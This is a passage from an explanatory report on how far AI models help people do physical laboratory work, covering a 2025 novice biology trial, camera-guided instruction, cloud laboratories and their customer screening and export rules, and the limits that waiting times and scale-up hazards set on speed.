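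A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for the models in the trial. These were mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the small effect.

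All of these models are now well out of date. In an account published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, one of the trial's co-authors writes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that a team of four had spent more than a year preparing it. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year. In November 2026, researchers who reanalysed the data still left tests of more advanced models to future studies.

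### What carries over to chemistry

Pipetting was the task closest to chemistry. Participants diluted a yellow dye to make 15 samples, each of which had to be within 5% of the right concentration. So few succeeded at first that on the second day the organisers began letting people move on with errors of up to 10%. Like the participants, a beginner in a chemistry laboratory would find accurate pipetting difficult and would face long procedures and shelves of irrelevant bottles.

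The work also differs in some ways that make chemistry harder. Cells multiply, so a beginner who loses half of them can wait for the rest to grow, but a chemist can't replace lost product this way. Biologists do much of their work in water at mild temperatures with standard kits, while chemists often need hot solvents, dry glassware and a workup that depends on what the reaction produced. The trial also provided a DNA sequencing service that returned results within a day. Chemists have nothing comparable that identifies an unknown organic compound as completely, and an NMR spectrum needs interpreting.

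Chemistry is easier to learn in one respect, because a chemistry student can make more attempts in eight weeks than one working with cells. A silica plate can show within minutes whether a reaction has worked, but cells may take days to show that something is wrong.

Applying the 1.4-fold estimate to chemistry would be a mistake, because some of these differences would raise it and others would lower it. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which both fields require. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial in synthetic chemistry.

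The overall result also combines three effects: an AI model can give people better instructions, it can diagnose what has gone wrong from a photograph, and people improve with practice whoever is advising them. These effects need to be separated because better models should quickly improve the first two but may hardly change the third.

### Better instructions

The AI group led at every step except the last step of DNA assembly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines what went wrong at that step. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

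Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. This requires only information, so a language model should have been able to help. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 succeeded in the end, so the failures appeared to come from a lack of bench skill.

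The notebooks told a different story. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones:

| Stage, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), instead of 21% (12 out of 56). The other 17 people with a workable plan failed. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

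Bad instructions thus caused a large share of the failures at this task, perhaps more than half, which is a reason not to treat the trial as a measure of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial would probably show a larger benefit from AI at this step.

Chemistry has similar traps. In the AutoLabs study, models without reasoning specified a hundredth of the right volume of an additive. A beginner would have pipetted that volume, though a chemist would probably have noticed the error. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often cannot recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. As they gained experience between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while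 those in the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped.

Models may also be able to write down things that experts leave out. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), novice tutors responded to students' mistakes using guidelines in which a model had put expert tutors' tacit knowledge into words. This approach is promising for the weak kind of tacit knowledge. Tutors work in words, though, so their skill is easier to put into written guidelines than a manual skill like scraping crystals off filter paper.

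### Better diagnosis

A photograph can show a model details that a beginner would not think to mention. In the 2025 trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded images. The number of images a person uploaded did not predict success at growing cells, but the images may still have helped, since people in trouble may upload more of them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Unlike typed answers, videos show how a skilled person moves.

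Diagnosis also depends on how well the model reads ordinary laboratory images, which are often less clear than published ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests this ability with a benchmark. Even a model that reads images perfectly is limited to the information they contain. A photograph of damp aspirin crystals may show that they are clumping, but not how much water they hold.

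A camera that runs all the time removes the need for the person to decide when to ask. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, describe APEX, a system developed at Harvard University and the company UltraReality Technology. The user wears mixed-reality goggles, which film the work and overlay instructions on the view. The system works in four stages:

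1. A planning agent writes out the procedure, using its knowledge base and online documents.
2. A second agent turns each picture into a description of the tools, materials and actions in view.
3. A third compares recent descriptions with the procedure to work out which step the user has reached.
4. A fourth checks the work so far for mistakes, corrects them and displays the next action.

The team also filmed experts carrying out the procedures and matched the recordings to each step. In principle, this addresses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about unconscious skill, because a recording captures movements that the expert could not have described. However, an expert must perform the procedure first.

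Lin and colleagues tested APEX in a cleanroom, on tasks closer to materials chemistry than to biology. One was spin-coating, in which a machine spins a disc to spread liquid into a thin film. Beginners wearing the goggles produced a film of the right thickness on their first attempt, but those with only the operating manual failed to make a continuous film or got a thickness far outside the target range. On another machine, which etches surfaces with reactive gas, beginners with the goggles performed about as well as a typical experienced user, while those with the manual often missed steps or did them in the wrong order.

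These effects are much larger than those in the 2025 trial, but the comparison here was with a manual, which is a weaker alternative than the whole internet. Some of the benefit may also have come from showing one instruction at a time. The machines did most of the delicate work, and the user mainly had to choose the right settings and press the right buttons in order. The tests therefore measured sequence and timing more than the dexterity needed for a harder task, such as filtering a sticky solid.

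Scientists seem to want this sort of help mainly for things they cannot watch themselves. In the interviews in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), one scientist imagined a camera system that would track what she normally watches when something else was going wrong and she couldn't look. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that providing help before an error spreads matters more than recognising the error. The system also has to distinguish real mistakes from harmless variations. For example, a chemist who swirls a flask instead of stirring it may not want an alarm each time.

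### Practised skill

Jia and colleagues estimate how long different laboratory skills take to learn. Their estimates are for biology, but each skill has a counterpart in chemistry:

| Skill | Example from chemistry | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Pipetting, weighing, filtering | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a whole procedure | Making aspirin in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
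| Recognising common failures | Damp crystals, or an oil where crystals should be | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure | Adapting a recipe to different equipment | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new failures | A yield that falls for no documented reason | Years |

They conclude that people exaggerate the barrier by treating all of this as one skill. As evidence that the basics are learnable, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year. But most of those people had teachers, so the figures show that the skills are common, not that they are easy to learn alone.

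The 2025 trial provides better evidence on learning alone. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI. The organisers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. But only 6.6% of the group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

Both groups had the same time at the bench, so comparing them cannot show how much practice contributed. The APEX tests also don't show whether a beginner who succeeds with the goggles on has learned to do the job without them. When an AI system is directing the person, this matters only if the connection fails or the next problem isn't visible to the system.

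A chemistry trial could separate the effects of better instructions, cameras and practice by having people do a harmless task ten times, such as purifying impure aspirin. Every participant would start with the same written method. One group would use only that, a second could also type questions to a model, a third could add photographs, and a fourth would wear goggles with cameras. On the first attempt, the second group's lead over the first would mostly reflect better instructions, and any further lead in the third and fourth groups would reflect what the cameras add. The first group's improvement between the first and tenth attempts would measure practice. Someone outside the trial would need to dry, weigh and test every sample, because a beginner's report that the crystals look pure is unreliable.

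## Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. The customer specifies an experiment in software, the operator's machines and staff carry it out, and the customer downloads the results. An AI agent could in principle be the customer, which would let it use a large laboratory without having its own robot. How far this removes the physical constraint depends on what the operator's staff and machines can do and which experiments the operator agrees to run.

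### What makes it a cloud laboratory

The term "cloud laboratory" has no generally accepted definition, according to Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, a study of export controls by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They use it for any laboratory that offers modular automated operations as a service. A cloud laboratory lets outsiders submit work remotely, while a self-driving laboratory uses software to choose the next experiment. A facility can be either or both, although some people treat the terms as synonyms.

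Cloud laboratories also compete with two other services that do chemistry for customers:

| Service | What the customer specifies | What the customer usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratory | The steps, in the operator's software | Data, sometimes samples |
| Contract research firm | A question or study, worked out with the firm's scientists | A report, sometimes samples |
| Supplier of made-to-order compounds | A structure | The compound |

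An AI agent using a cloud laboratory has to get the volumes, times and temperatures right, whereas one ordering from a supplier such as Onepot only has to pick a structure from the catalogue. Contract research firms can work from a vague request because their own scientists turn it into a workable experiment.

### Testing aspirin from a distance

Suppose a college teacher wants to know how much unreacted salicylic acid remains in five batches of aspirin made by students. The college has no liquid chromatography instrument, so she sends the job to Emerald Cloud Lab, a US company that has run a remote laboratory for more than a decade. She plans to inject each of the five samples and five reference solutions three times. At 20 minutes per injection, the 30 injections take 10 hours.

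Her job would pass through roughly these stages:

| Stage | Where staff handle material | Where staff make a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Nowhere | Whether to take her on as a customer |
| Submitting the experiment | Nowhere | None, unless she asks for help with the software |
| Review | Nowhere | Whether the samples and steps are safe, lawful and possible |
| Delivery and stock check | Unpacking and storing her vials, restocking solvent | Whether the delivery matches her description |
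| Execution | Weighing crystals, loading vials and solvent | Whether to stop if something looks wrong |
| Data return | Storing, returning or discarding leftovers | Whether a disputed result needs investigating |

According to Brockmann and colleagues, cloud laboratories generally ask new customers for personal details, a company or university affiliation, and payment information. At Emerald Cloud Lab, the customer then writes out the experiment in the company's software. The *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) requires customers to describe their samples truthfully and match each one to a "Model", the software's description of a substance. If a potentially hazardous substance has no Model yet, the company must certify one before it accepts the sample, though this should not be a problem for aspirin.

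Her experiment then has the status "Accepted", which means it is waiting for instruments or materials. She can mail in her own materials or buy them from the company's stock. Once the run is over, the software stores the data for her to download. Emerald gives no scientific advice, so she has to interpret the peaks herself.

She also has to foresee problems that a chemist in the room would handle on the spot. Aspirin slowly breaks down into salicylic acid in water. If someone dissolves all five samples at the start and the last one waits ten hours to be injected, the instrument may correctly measure salicylic acid that was not in the crystals. She can avoid this by choosing a better solvent or having each sample dissolved just before injection, but only if she knows about the problem and includes the remedy in her instructions.

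### The staff inside an automated laboratory

In September 2022, a journalist toured Emerald's laboratory near San Francisco by telepresence robot at one in the morning. More than 100 instruments were running experiments for customers around the world. No scientists were present, but a few staff were loading reagents and samples, following instructions on screens attached to their trolleys. They also unwrapped parcels, lifted heavy containers of liquid and operated instruments that nobody had managed to automate. Most had previously worked for Amazon. Emerald had first hired scientists and laboratory technicians, but the job gave them too little to think about.

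That account is four years old, and the share of work done by people has probably changed since. But Emerald Cloud Lab still advertises manual work as part of its service. In August 2026, its home page, *Transcend the LAB*, listed handling solids, preparing stock solutions, evaporating solvent and freeze-drying as techniques that are considered hard to automate but that customers can script like any robotic step. If a line of code calls for weighing 50 mg of powder, a person may well do the weighing, following an instruction on a screen.

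A person can handle a waxy solid that a dispenser cannot. These staff also do the same operations every day, with equipment the company knows and maintains, so they are likely to be much more reliable than the beginners in the 2025 biology trial.

A cloud laboratory also needs fewer people than the same instruments would if they were spread across many laboratories. When Carnegie Mellon University was planning its cloud laboratory with Emerald, it expected half a dozen technicians to keep the laboratory running day and night. If those six were the entire staff and each worked 40 hours a week, an average of 1.4 people would be on duty.

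Staff sometimes have to exercise judgement as well as do manual work. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein without living cells. The project tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost by about 40%, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. At one point, GPT-5 included so many new reagents that it specified a negative volume of water. Technicians noticed the error and ran the mixtures at a slightly larger total volume.

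If the reagents for a 20 µL reaction add up to 22 µL, the recipe calls for −2 µL of water. Running the reaction at 22 µL reduces every concentration to 91% of the intended value, which is acceptable for a screening experiment, provided that somebody records the change. A simple software check could catch a negative volume, but staff may still encounter problems that nobody predicted, such as a precipitate.

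Many cloud laboratories provide data during the run and let customers adjust the experiment, but Brockmann and colleagues point out that this does not replace watching in person, which allows more frequent checks and earlier diagnosis of mistakes. They conclude that customers still need laboratory experience to set up an experiment well and anticipate where it may fail. Current AI models can supply more of this knowledge than those of early 2025 could, but they too must follow the experiment remotely.

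Remote access therefore moves the physical work to the operator. This is still a large change for the teacher. She was physically constrained because nobody at her college could measure salicylic acid accurately, and now her main obstacles are the price and the operator's permission. But this is true only for work the operator offers, which includes few options for anyone who wants to make a compound instead of testing one.

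### What the laboratories sell in 2026

Of the two main commercial services, Emerald offers by far the wider range. Its home page lists more than 200 instrument models, including NMR and mass spectrometers. It also lists disciplines from analytical chemistry to cell biology, but organic, synthetic and medicinal chemistry are marked "coming soon".

The company's programming language is further along. *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language* (Frezza and Kleinbaum, 2026), a guide by Emerald's founders, devotes a chapter to organic synthesis and reports that laboratories using the language had run more than a million experimental protocols by 2025. The chapter need not conflict with the "coming soon" label, because a language can include commands for a reaction before the public service is ready to sell it. The language is therefore a poor guide to what a customer can order today.

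Emerald's terms rule out clinical research and the diagnosis or treatment of patients. Samples must be suitable for a laboratory at biosafety level 2, which covers moderate biological hazards, and must not be radioactive, highly volatile or otherwise dangerous. A strict reading of the volatility rule might exclude some common laboratory solvents as samples, though the company surely stocks solvents for its own instruments.

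The only detailed price available for Emerald Cloud Lab is a specimen quote from June 2020, which charged a start-up company $30,295 a month after discounts of almost $25,000. The plan let the customer run two experiments at once and included 300 hours of instrument time a month. It also covered washing glassware and disposing of 7.5 kg of waste, which descriptions of remote science often leave out. If the customer used all 300 hours, each would cost about $101, and the aspirin test would use about $1,010 worth of instrument time. If the test were the only job that month, it would cost the full $30,295. Prices may have changed a lot since then, but a subscription like this clearly suits a company with a steady flow of work better than a teacher with a single five-vial job.

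Ginkgo sells single experiments through its cloud laboratory, which opened on 2 March 2026 with three protocols. By July, Ginkgo Cloud Lab listed 14, none of them an organic synthesis. Most involve making a protein and measuring how much has formed. These cost $39 to $199 per sample, with results in five days to three weeks. Testing 96 protein sequences with the cheapest of them would cost $3,744, about an eighth of Emerald's monthly rate in 2020.

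Ginkgo deliberately offers a short menu of protocols. In LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*, chief executive Jason Kelly says that earlier cloud laboratories ran into trouble with customised protocols that nobody had tested on their machines. When the experiments failed, customers tended to blame the laboratory. Ginkgo therefore tests each protocol without liquids, then with them, and checks that the biology works before selling it. At launch, the company accepted no outside samples and shipped no material back. Customers sent in a DNA sequence and received only data, such as how well a protein formed.

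That makes the service much simpler to run, because staff don't have to identify the contents of customers' vials and can prepare the same reagents for every order. The restriction may not last, since Ginkgo wants to eventually offer almost any experiment that would help develop a biotechnology product. According to Ginkgo Bioworks, customers can already propose their own protocols and receive a feasibility report and a quote. The company is also moving all its own research services onto the automated laboratory in Boston and closing its traditional benches.

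The two companies treat AI customers differently. Emerald's terms restrict use to people working through its interfaces and forbid several kinds of automated access without written permission. Ginkgo publishes ordering instructions for AI agents, which can look up services and submit an order that leads to a payment page. This makes it convenient to order a protein test through an agent, but the agent can't order any physical work that a human customer couldn't.

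Carnegie Mellon University said in 2023 that its laboratory had more than 130 pieces of equipment, with robots and technicians to run the experiments. Strateos, an early provider, has been shifting from renting out its own laboratories towards installing its software at customers' sites. The US Department of Energy is paying for a 97-robot laboratory in Washington State, which Ginkgo is due to finish by 2030.

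The most relevant project for synthetic chemists may be an open-access autonomous chemistry laboratory that is only starting. UCLA's *Abigail Doyle and collaborators awarded $19.5 million* announced in August 2026 that Doyle and her collaborators had received $19.5 million to establish it. If outside chemists can submit work to the laboratory remotely, it would fill an obvious gap.

### How many there are

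The best-known count comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In April 2025, its researchers described the size, location, equipment and scientific focus of 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Documenting Cloud Labs*. Rob Reid, a writer who discussed the subject on Sam Harris's podcast, gave a higher figure of "dozens, maybe a hundred". Critics of that figure replied that only a handful sell services to outside scientists, and that most of RAND's 15 are private platforms that companies run for themselves.

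Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If the term covers only laboratories where any approved customer can write a flexible experiment and run it on a wide range of instruments, Emerald clearly qualifies, but Ginkgo is doubtful because its menu is fixed. Including laboratories with fixed menus or a single speciality adds Ginkgo and firms such as Arctoris, a British company that tests potential drugs. Including private platforms as well brings the number to RAND's 15 or so. Also counting university robots and automated contract research firms could easily bring it to dozens.

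Published examples of cloud laboratories are not all the same kind of business. Brockmann and colleagues name Automata among the early cloud laboratories, but in the slogan they cite, the company offers hardware, software and support to other organizations' automation teams. This suggests that Automata equips laboratories rather than running experiments for customers.

The narrow count is the most useful for judging what an outside customer or AI agent can do, because they cannot use a private platform that accepts no orders. A broader count may be better for a regulator, since a private platform can open to customers later. In mid-2026, neither of the two main commercial services advertised that customers could submit a written procedure for a new organic molecule and get the product back.

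### Checks on customers and their orders

The operator of a cloud laboratory does the physical work, so it can refuse a request. Customer verification means confirming who the customer is and whether the request makes sense for their organisation, while order review means examining the substances and steps involved. Good screening requires both, since a request that is routine for a drug company might raise questions if it came from a paint manufacturer.

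Operators have their own safety reasons to review orders. Emerald's staff handle the samples, so a mislabeled sample could injure them. The company's terms let it inspect customers' samples and instructions, refuse any experiment for any reason, suspend accounts, and destroy or return dangerous material. Customers who want to use restricted substances must provide the legal paperwork. In 2022, cloud laboratories said they reviewed every scheduled experiment and could flag or reject any that looked illegal or dangerous.

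Automation also produces unusually complete records. A chemist may leave a spill or an extra hour of stirring out of a notebook, while an automated laboratory logs each programmed action with its data. Brockmann and colleagues note that investigators could use such logs as evidence. For manual steps, however, the logs may contain only a technician's confirmation that the step is finished.

Supporters of stronger rules want operators to share a standard. Without one, a careful operator pays for checks that a competitor can skip. In 2024, two RAND researchers argued for standardised biosecurity measures across cloud laboratories. Brockmann and colleagues recommend staff training and internal compliance programmes, which set out who is responsible for checking what.

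The main objections to checks are that they cost too much and are out of proportion to the risk. Start-ups have few staff to spare for compliance, and Brockmann and colleagues question how much verification an operator can reasonably be expected to do. Inspecting experiments may also worry customers who are keeping an unpatented drug secret. Some biosecurity researchers add that the present risk is easy to exaggerate, because few of these laboratories exist and new customers usually have to discuss their plans with the staff. This seems a good argument against treating cloud laboratories as an emergency but a weak one against checks, because it is cheaper to build a review process for a few operators and customers than to add one after the industry has grown.

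The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a bill from January 2026, would introduce customer screening for suppliers of synthetic DNA while limiting the burden. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and the bill would exempt clearly harmless products. A similar rule for cloud laboratories would let the aspirin test through with hardly any delay.

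### What the law requires

Ordinary laws still apply when the customer is remote. Emerald's terms refer to federal and Texas rules on controlled drugs and to regulations on shipping hazardous materials. Another clause places the physical laboratory in California, and local rules depend on the laboratory's location rather than the customer's. Beyond what these laws require, much of the checking of experiments appears to be voluntary. Brockmann and colleagues found that public discussion of security had led at least some operators to screen the experiments they receive.

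The main US proposal on cloud laboratories would direct the National Science Foundation to plan a national network within a year, create at least two new laboratories within two years, and create at least three more within four years. It aims to give scientists access to equipment and to produce biological data for training AI models. NSCEB's *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)* (2026), a summary by the congressional commission that supports the bill, mentions plans for cybersecurity, access and intellectual property, but not customer verification. AIP's *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology (Cloud LAB) Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, records the bill's introduction in the House in March 2026 and no later action.

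Export controls apply in many countries. The Australia Group, an informal group of 43 participants that includes the European Union, agrees on lists of chemicals, organisms and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Its members then require licences for exporting them. A remote experiment can involve four kinds of export:

- Goods, if the customer posts a sample abroad or the operator sends a product back.
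- Technology, meaning specific technical information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.
- Software, if the operator provides a program that is on a control list.
- Technical assistance, such as training or help with designing an experiment.

If the teacher worked in Canada, posting her vials to the United States would be an export of goods, but aspirin is not a controlled chemical, and the purity figures sent back would not be controlled technology. Exporters can also need a licence for unlisted items if they know, or the authorities warn them, that the items may be meant for a weapons programme. Emerald's terms require the company and its customers to follow US export rules and sanctions, and make customers responsible for how they use the service.

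Brockmann and colleagues think these controls help but don't fit remote services well. Legislators wrote them largely for shipments, and countries disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use software on a server counts as exporting it. An operator with customers in ten countries may therefore struggle to work out its obligations, even if it wants to meet them. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that licensing authorities identify the operators in their own country, talk to them early and publish guidance that covers cloud computing. Some evidence for this approach comes from biosecurity, where a 2014 Canadian government evaluation found that raising awareness was a more cost-effective way of getting laboratories to comply with the rules.

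## Speed and quantity when planning is fast

An AI agent can write an order for a cloud laboratory in minutes, but results from Ginkgo's laboratory take five days to three weeks. Faster planning shortens only the planning stage. The rest of a project is spent handling material and waiting for reactions and instruments.

### A ten-day cycle

Suppose a chemist is improving a reaction in repeated cycles. In each cycle she spends two days planning, six days handling material, and two days waiting for reactions and instruments to finish. If an AI model makes planning instant, each cycle still takes eight days, so she completes cycles 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as fast.

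| | Planning | Handling | Waiting | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cycle | 2 days | 6 days | 2 days | 10 days | – |
| Instant planning | 0 | 6 days | 2 days | 8 days | 1.25-fold |
| Handling also cut to one day | 0 | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 3.3-fold |
| Handling also instant | 0 | 0 | 2 days | 2 days | 5-fold |

As long as she has to wait two days, no planner or robot can make the cycle more than five times as fast. Programmers call this rule Amdahl's law.

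The share of time each step takes varies greatly between laboratories. ScatterLab, which makes nanoparticles and measures them with X-rays, completes a cycle in about 17 minutes. According to *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025), synthesis takes about 9 minutes, measurement 2, washing 3.5 and choosing the next experiment 2. Choosing the next experiment instantly would make the cycle only 1.13 times as fast. The team could get the same gain by running the existing software while the machine washes itself.

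Ceramics take much longer. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, describe a version of the A-Lab inside a glovebox. On average, its robots need 19 minutes to dispense the powders for a sample, 20 to mix them, and 37 to grind the product and prepare it for X-ray diffraction. Heating takes 21 hours. Even if the robots did their work instantly, the total would fall by only 6%. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues more generally that in slow, high-value research, physical experiments now take up most of the schedule, rather than the AI agent's turns.

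Some waiting times can be shortened. Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that some measurements take seconds, while testing a material's stability in air can take years. A quick measurement can replace the slow one if the two correlate, but the correlation may fail for new materials, so someone has to keep checking it.

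Shorter heating can also make the results worse. The original A-Lab held its samples at the top temperature for only four hours. Szymanski and colleagues say that longer heating could have given purer products, and that slow reactions hindered the synthesis of 11 of the 17 targets the lab failed to make.

### Parallel experiments

The glovebox system has two furnaces that each hold up to six samples, so it can heat 12 samples every 21 hours, or about 14 a day. A single furnace holding one sample could heat about one a day. The added capacity increases throughput but doesn't shorten the 21 hours each sample takes.

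More furnaces would raise output until another stage became the limit. Grinding and X-ray preparation take 37 minutes per sample, which would allow 39 samples a day if all the stations worked at once. That is enough to keep about six furnaces busy, though the glovebox has little room for them.

Samples that share a furnace must share a heating programme. In the original A-Lab, software predicted a temperature for each recipe, but the team used one average temperature per target so that several recipes could be heated together. The team therefore heated some samples at higher or lower temperatures than the software recommended.

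Running experiments in parallel cannot shorten a sequence in which each step needs the previous result. In *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information*, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2026) used the A-Lab to look for ceramics that conduct sodium ions, for batteries. One early sample, with equal amounts of hafnium, zirconium and germanium, was only about 53% desired crystal by weight. The software identified the impurities and used the size of the crystal's repeating unit to estimate the crystal's actual composition. It then proposed a recipe with much less germanium, which produced only the desired crystal.

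A hundred more furnaces would not have let the lab start that second experiment any sooner, because its recipe depended on measurements from the first. (The team had deliberately begun with a mixture that was likely to fail, so the improvement is larger than a typical round would give.)

A laboratory can sometimes replace a sequence of experiments with a single round that tests every combination of settings. Suppose a procedure has five settings, each with three options. Choosing the best option for one setting at a time takes 15 experiments in five rounds. Testing every combination takes 3⁵ = 243 experiments but only one round. With ten settings, the numbers are 30 and 59,049, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

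Chemists cannot speed up a synthesis by running all its steps at once when each step uses the product of the one before. They can often make two halves of a molecule in parallel and then join them, but the steps within each half must still be done in order.

### Choosing better experiments

The fivefold limit applies to a single cycle. The length of a whole project is:

project time = number of rounds × time per round

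The chemist in the example finishes 1.25 times as fast if an AI model makes planning instant, and 2.5 times as fast if the model also halves the number of rounds. Better planning can therefore save much more time than faster planning.

During its 2023 run, the A-Lab recorded 88 reactions between pairs of solids. When a new recipe produced the same intermediate substances as an earlier one, the software could predict what would happen at higher temperatures and skip those experiments. Szymanski and colleagues report that this cut the number of possible recipes to search by up to 80%.

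Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much such software reduces the number of experiments needed. The median reduction was sixfold, and the range was 1.3-fold to 100-fold. However, most of the studies compared the software with random sampling, which is a weaker baseline than a chemist choosing the experiments.

One of the studies compared an optimisation program with 50 expert chemists, using yields that had already been measured. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program had overtaken their average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. So the program would be little help to someone who could run only five experiments. A language model trained on some chemistry might avoid the slow start.

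The size of the gain also depends on which experiments researchers count. In four rounds, the Smart Dope system beat the best result from 150 spread-out experiments on light-emitting quantum dots. The review lists this as a 37.5-fold acceleration, which is 150 ÷ 4. But Smart Dope had learned from those 150 experiments, so a laboratory starting without that data would have needed all 154 experiments.

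Combining better choices with parallel testing can speed up a whole project. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene. The team used robots to make metal powders, tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and used machine learning to guide the search. The project took 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60. This 12-fold speedup is plausible, but nobody carried out the 60-week version.

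### Is the A-Lab 100 times faster?

Sisson reports that the A-Lab iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but does not give the baseline. Similar figures have circulated since the lab opened, but they measure different things.

According to Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023), the A-Lab can process 100 to 200 samples a day, 50 to 100 times as many as a human, which implies that a person processes about two. Labman, which built the powder-handling station, advertises a 100-fold increase in throughput over manual synthesis and says work that took scientists "a day or so" now takes less than an hour. The time claim can only refer to preparing the powders, since the A-Lab's samples spent four hours at the top temperature.

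The lab's records show a smaller advantage over a person who processes two samples a day:

| Period | Samples | Samples per day | Compared with two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-day run in 2023 | 353 | 21 | 10 times |
| About 18 months to 2024 | About 3,500 | 6 | 3 times |

The second row, from *AlabOS*, includes repairs and idle time, so it measures the lab's use rather than its capacity. Even without those interruptions, the lab could not have reached the upper end of Berkeley Lab's range with its 2023 settings. Its one diffractometer took eight minutes per scan, which allows at most 180 scans a day, assuming that changing samples took no time.

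The claim about iteration is harder to defend. If a human researcher needed one day per round, a lab 100 times as fast would have to finish a round in 14 minutes, but the hold in the furnace alone takes four hours, whether a person or a robot uses it. With a target temperature of 900 °C, the 2023 heating programme took about seven hours before cooling began, so the lab could be 100 times as fast only if the human took about a month per round. A busy student might take a week, in which case an automated lab that finished a round every day would be seven times as fast.

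The hundredfold figure therefore makes most sense as a comparison of the lab's peak capacity in samples with that of one person doing everything by hand. The lab may have become faster since 2024, but supporting a claim about iteration speed requires measuring the time from one result to the next for both the lab and the human.

Gerbrand Ceder said in 2023 that the important thing was to iterate rapidly rather than work in parallel. In that year's run, however, 30 of the 36 confirmed successes came from recipes that software had based on the literature, and only six depended on learning from the lab's own failures.

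### From a small vial to a large vessel

All these samples are small. A reaction that works in a vial may fail in a large vessel, or become dangerous, because volume grows faster than surface area. Compare two cube-shaped vessels:

| | 1 cm sides | 10 cm sides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 cm³ | 1,000 cm³ | 1,000 times |
| Surface | 6 cm² | 600 cm² | 100 times |
| Surface per cm³ of contents | 6 cm² | 0.6 cm² | One tenth |

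Many reactions give out heat. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that heat production increases with the volume of the mixture, while heat removal depends on the surface area. A cube ten times as wide has only a tenth as much surface per cubic centimetre to lose heat through.

Suppose the mixture in the small cube settles at 1 °C above its surroundings. To lose heat at the same rate per cubic centimetre, the mixture in the large cube would have to be 10 °C above its surroundings. But by HSE's rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C rise, so the warmer mixture would produce almost twice as much heat. Losing that much heat would take a difference of nearly 20 °C, which would speed up the reaction again. In this example, the large cube's mixture produces heat faster than it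 loses it until the reactants run out. This is a thermal runaway, and it can burst the vessel. A chemist who had run the reaction only in the small cube would have had little warning, because the mixture there warms by only 1 °C.

An AI model can do this calculation instantly, but it needs data on how much heat the mixture releases and how quickly. Published data may give a first estimate, but beyond that somebody has to measure the heat release. HSE warns that testing an unknown reaction in a full-size reactor is unsafe, and says that competent, experienced people should choose and interpret the smaller tests. Willmot's *Safety by Design* attributes most of the risks of scaling up to changes in heat loss. Large vessels also take longer to mix, so different parts of the contents may react under different conditions.

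Advincula and Chen (2026), in *Chemical Reaction Engineering and Catalysis*, treat the move from bench to plant as a separate engineering task, in which a process must be safe and affordable as well as chemically sound. Ceder has described the A-Lab's powder method as "ready to scale" because it makes enough material to test in devices. This is an advantage over methods that make only a thin film. But heat must enter a large batch of powder through its surface, so the middle may stay too cool to react fully.

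### Equipment, maintenance and supply

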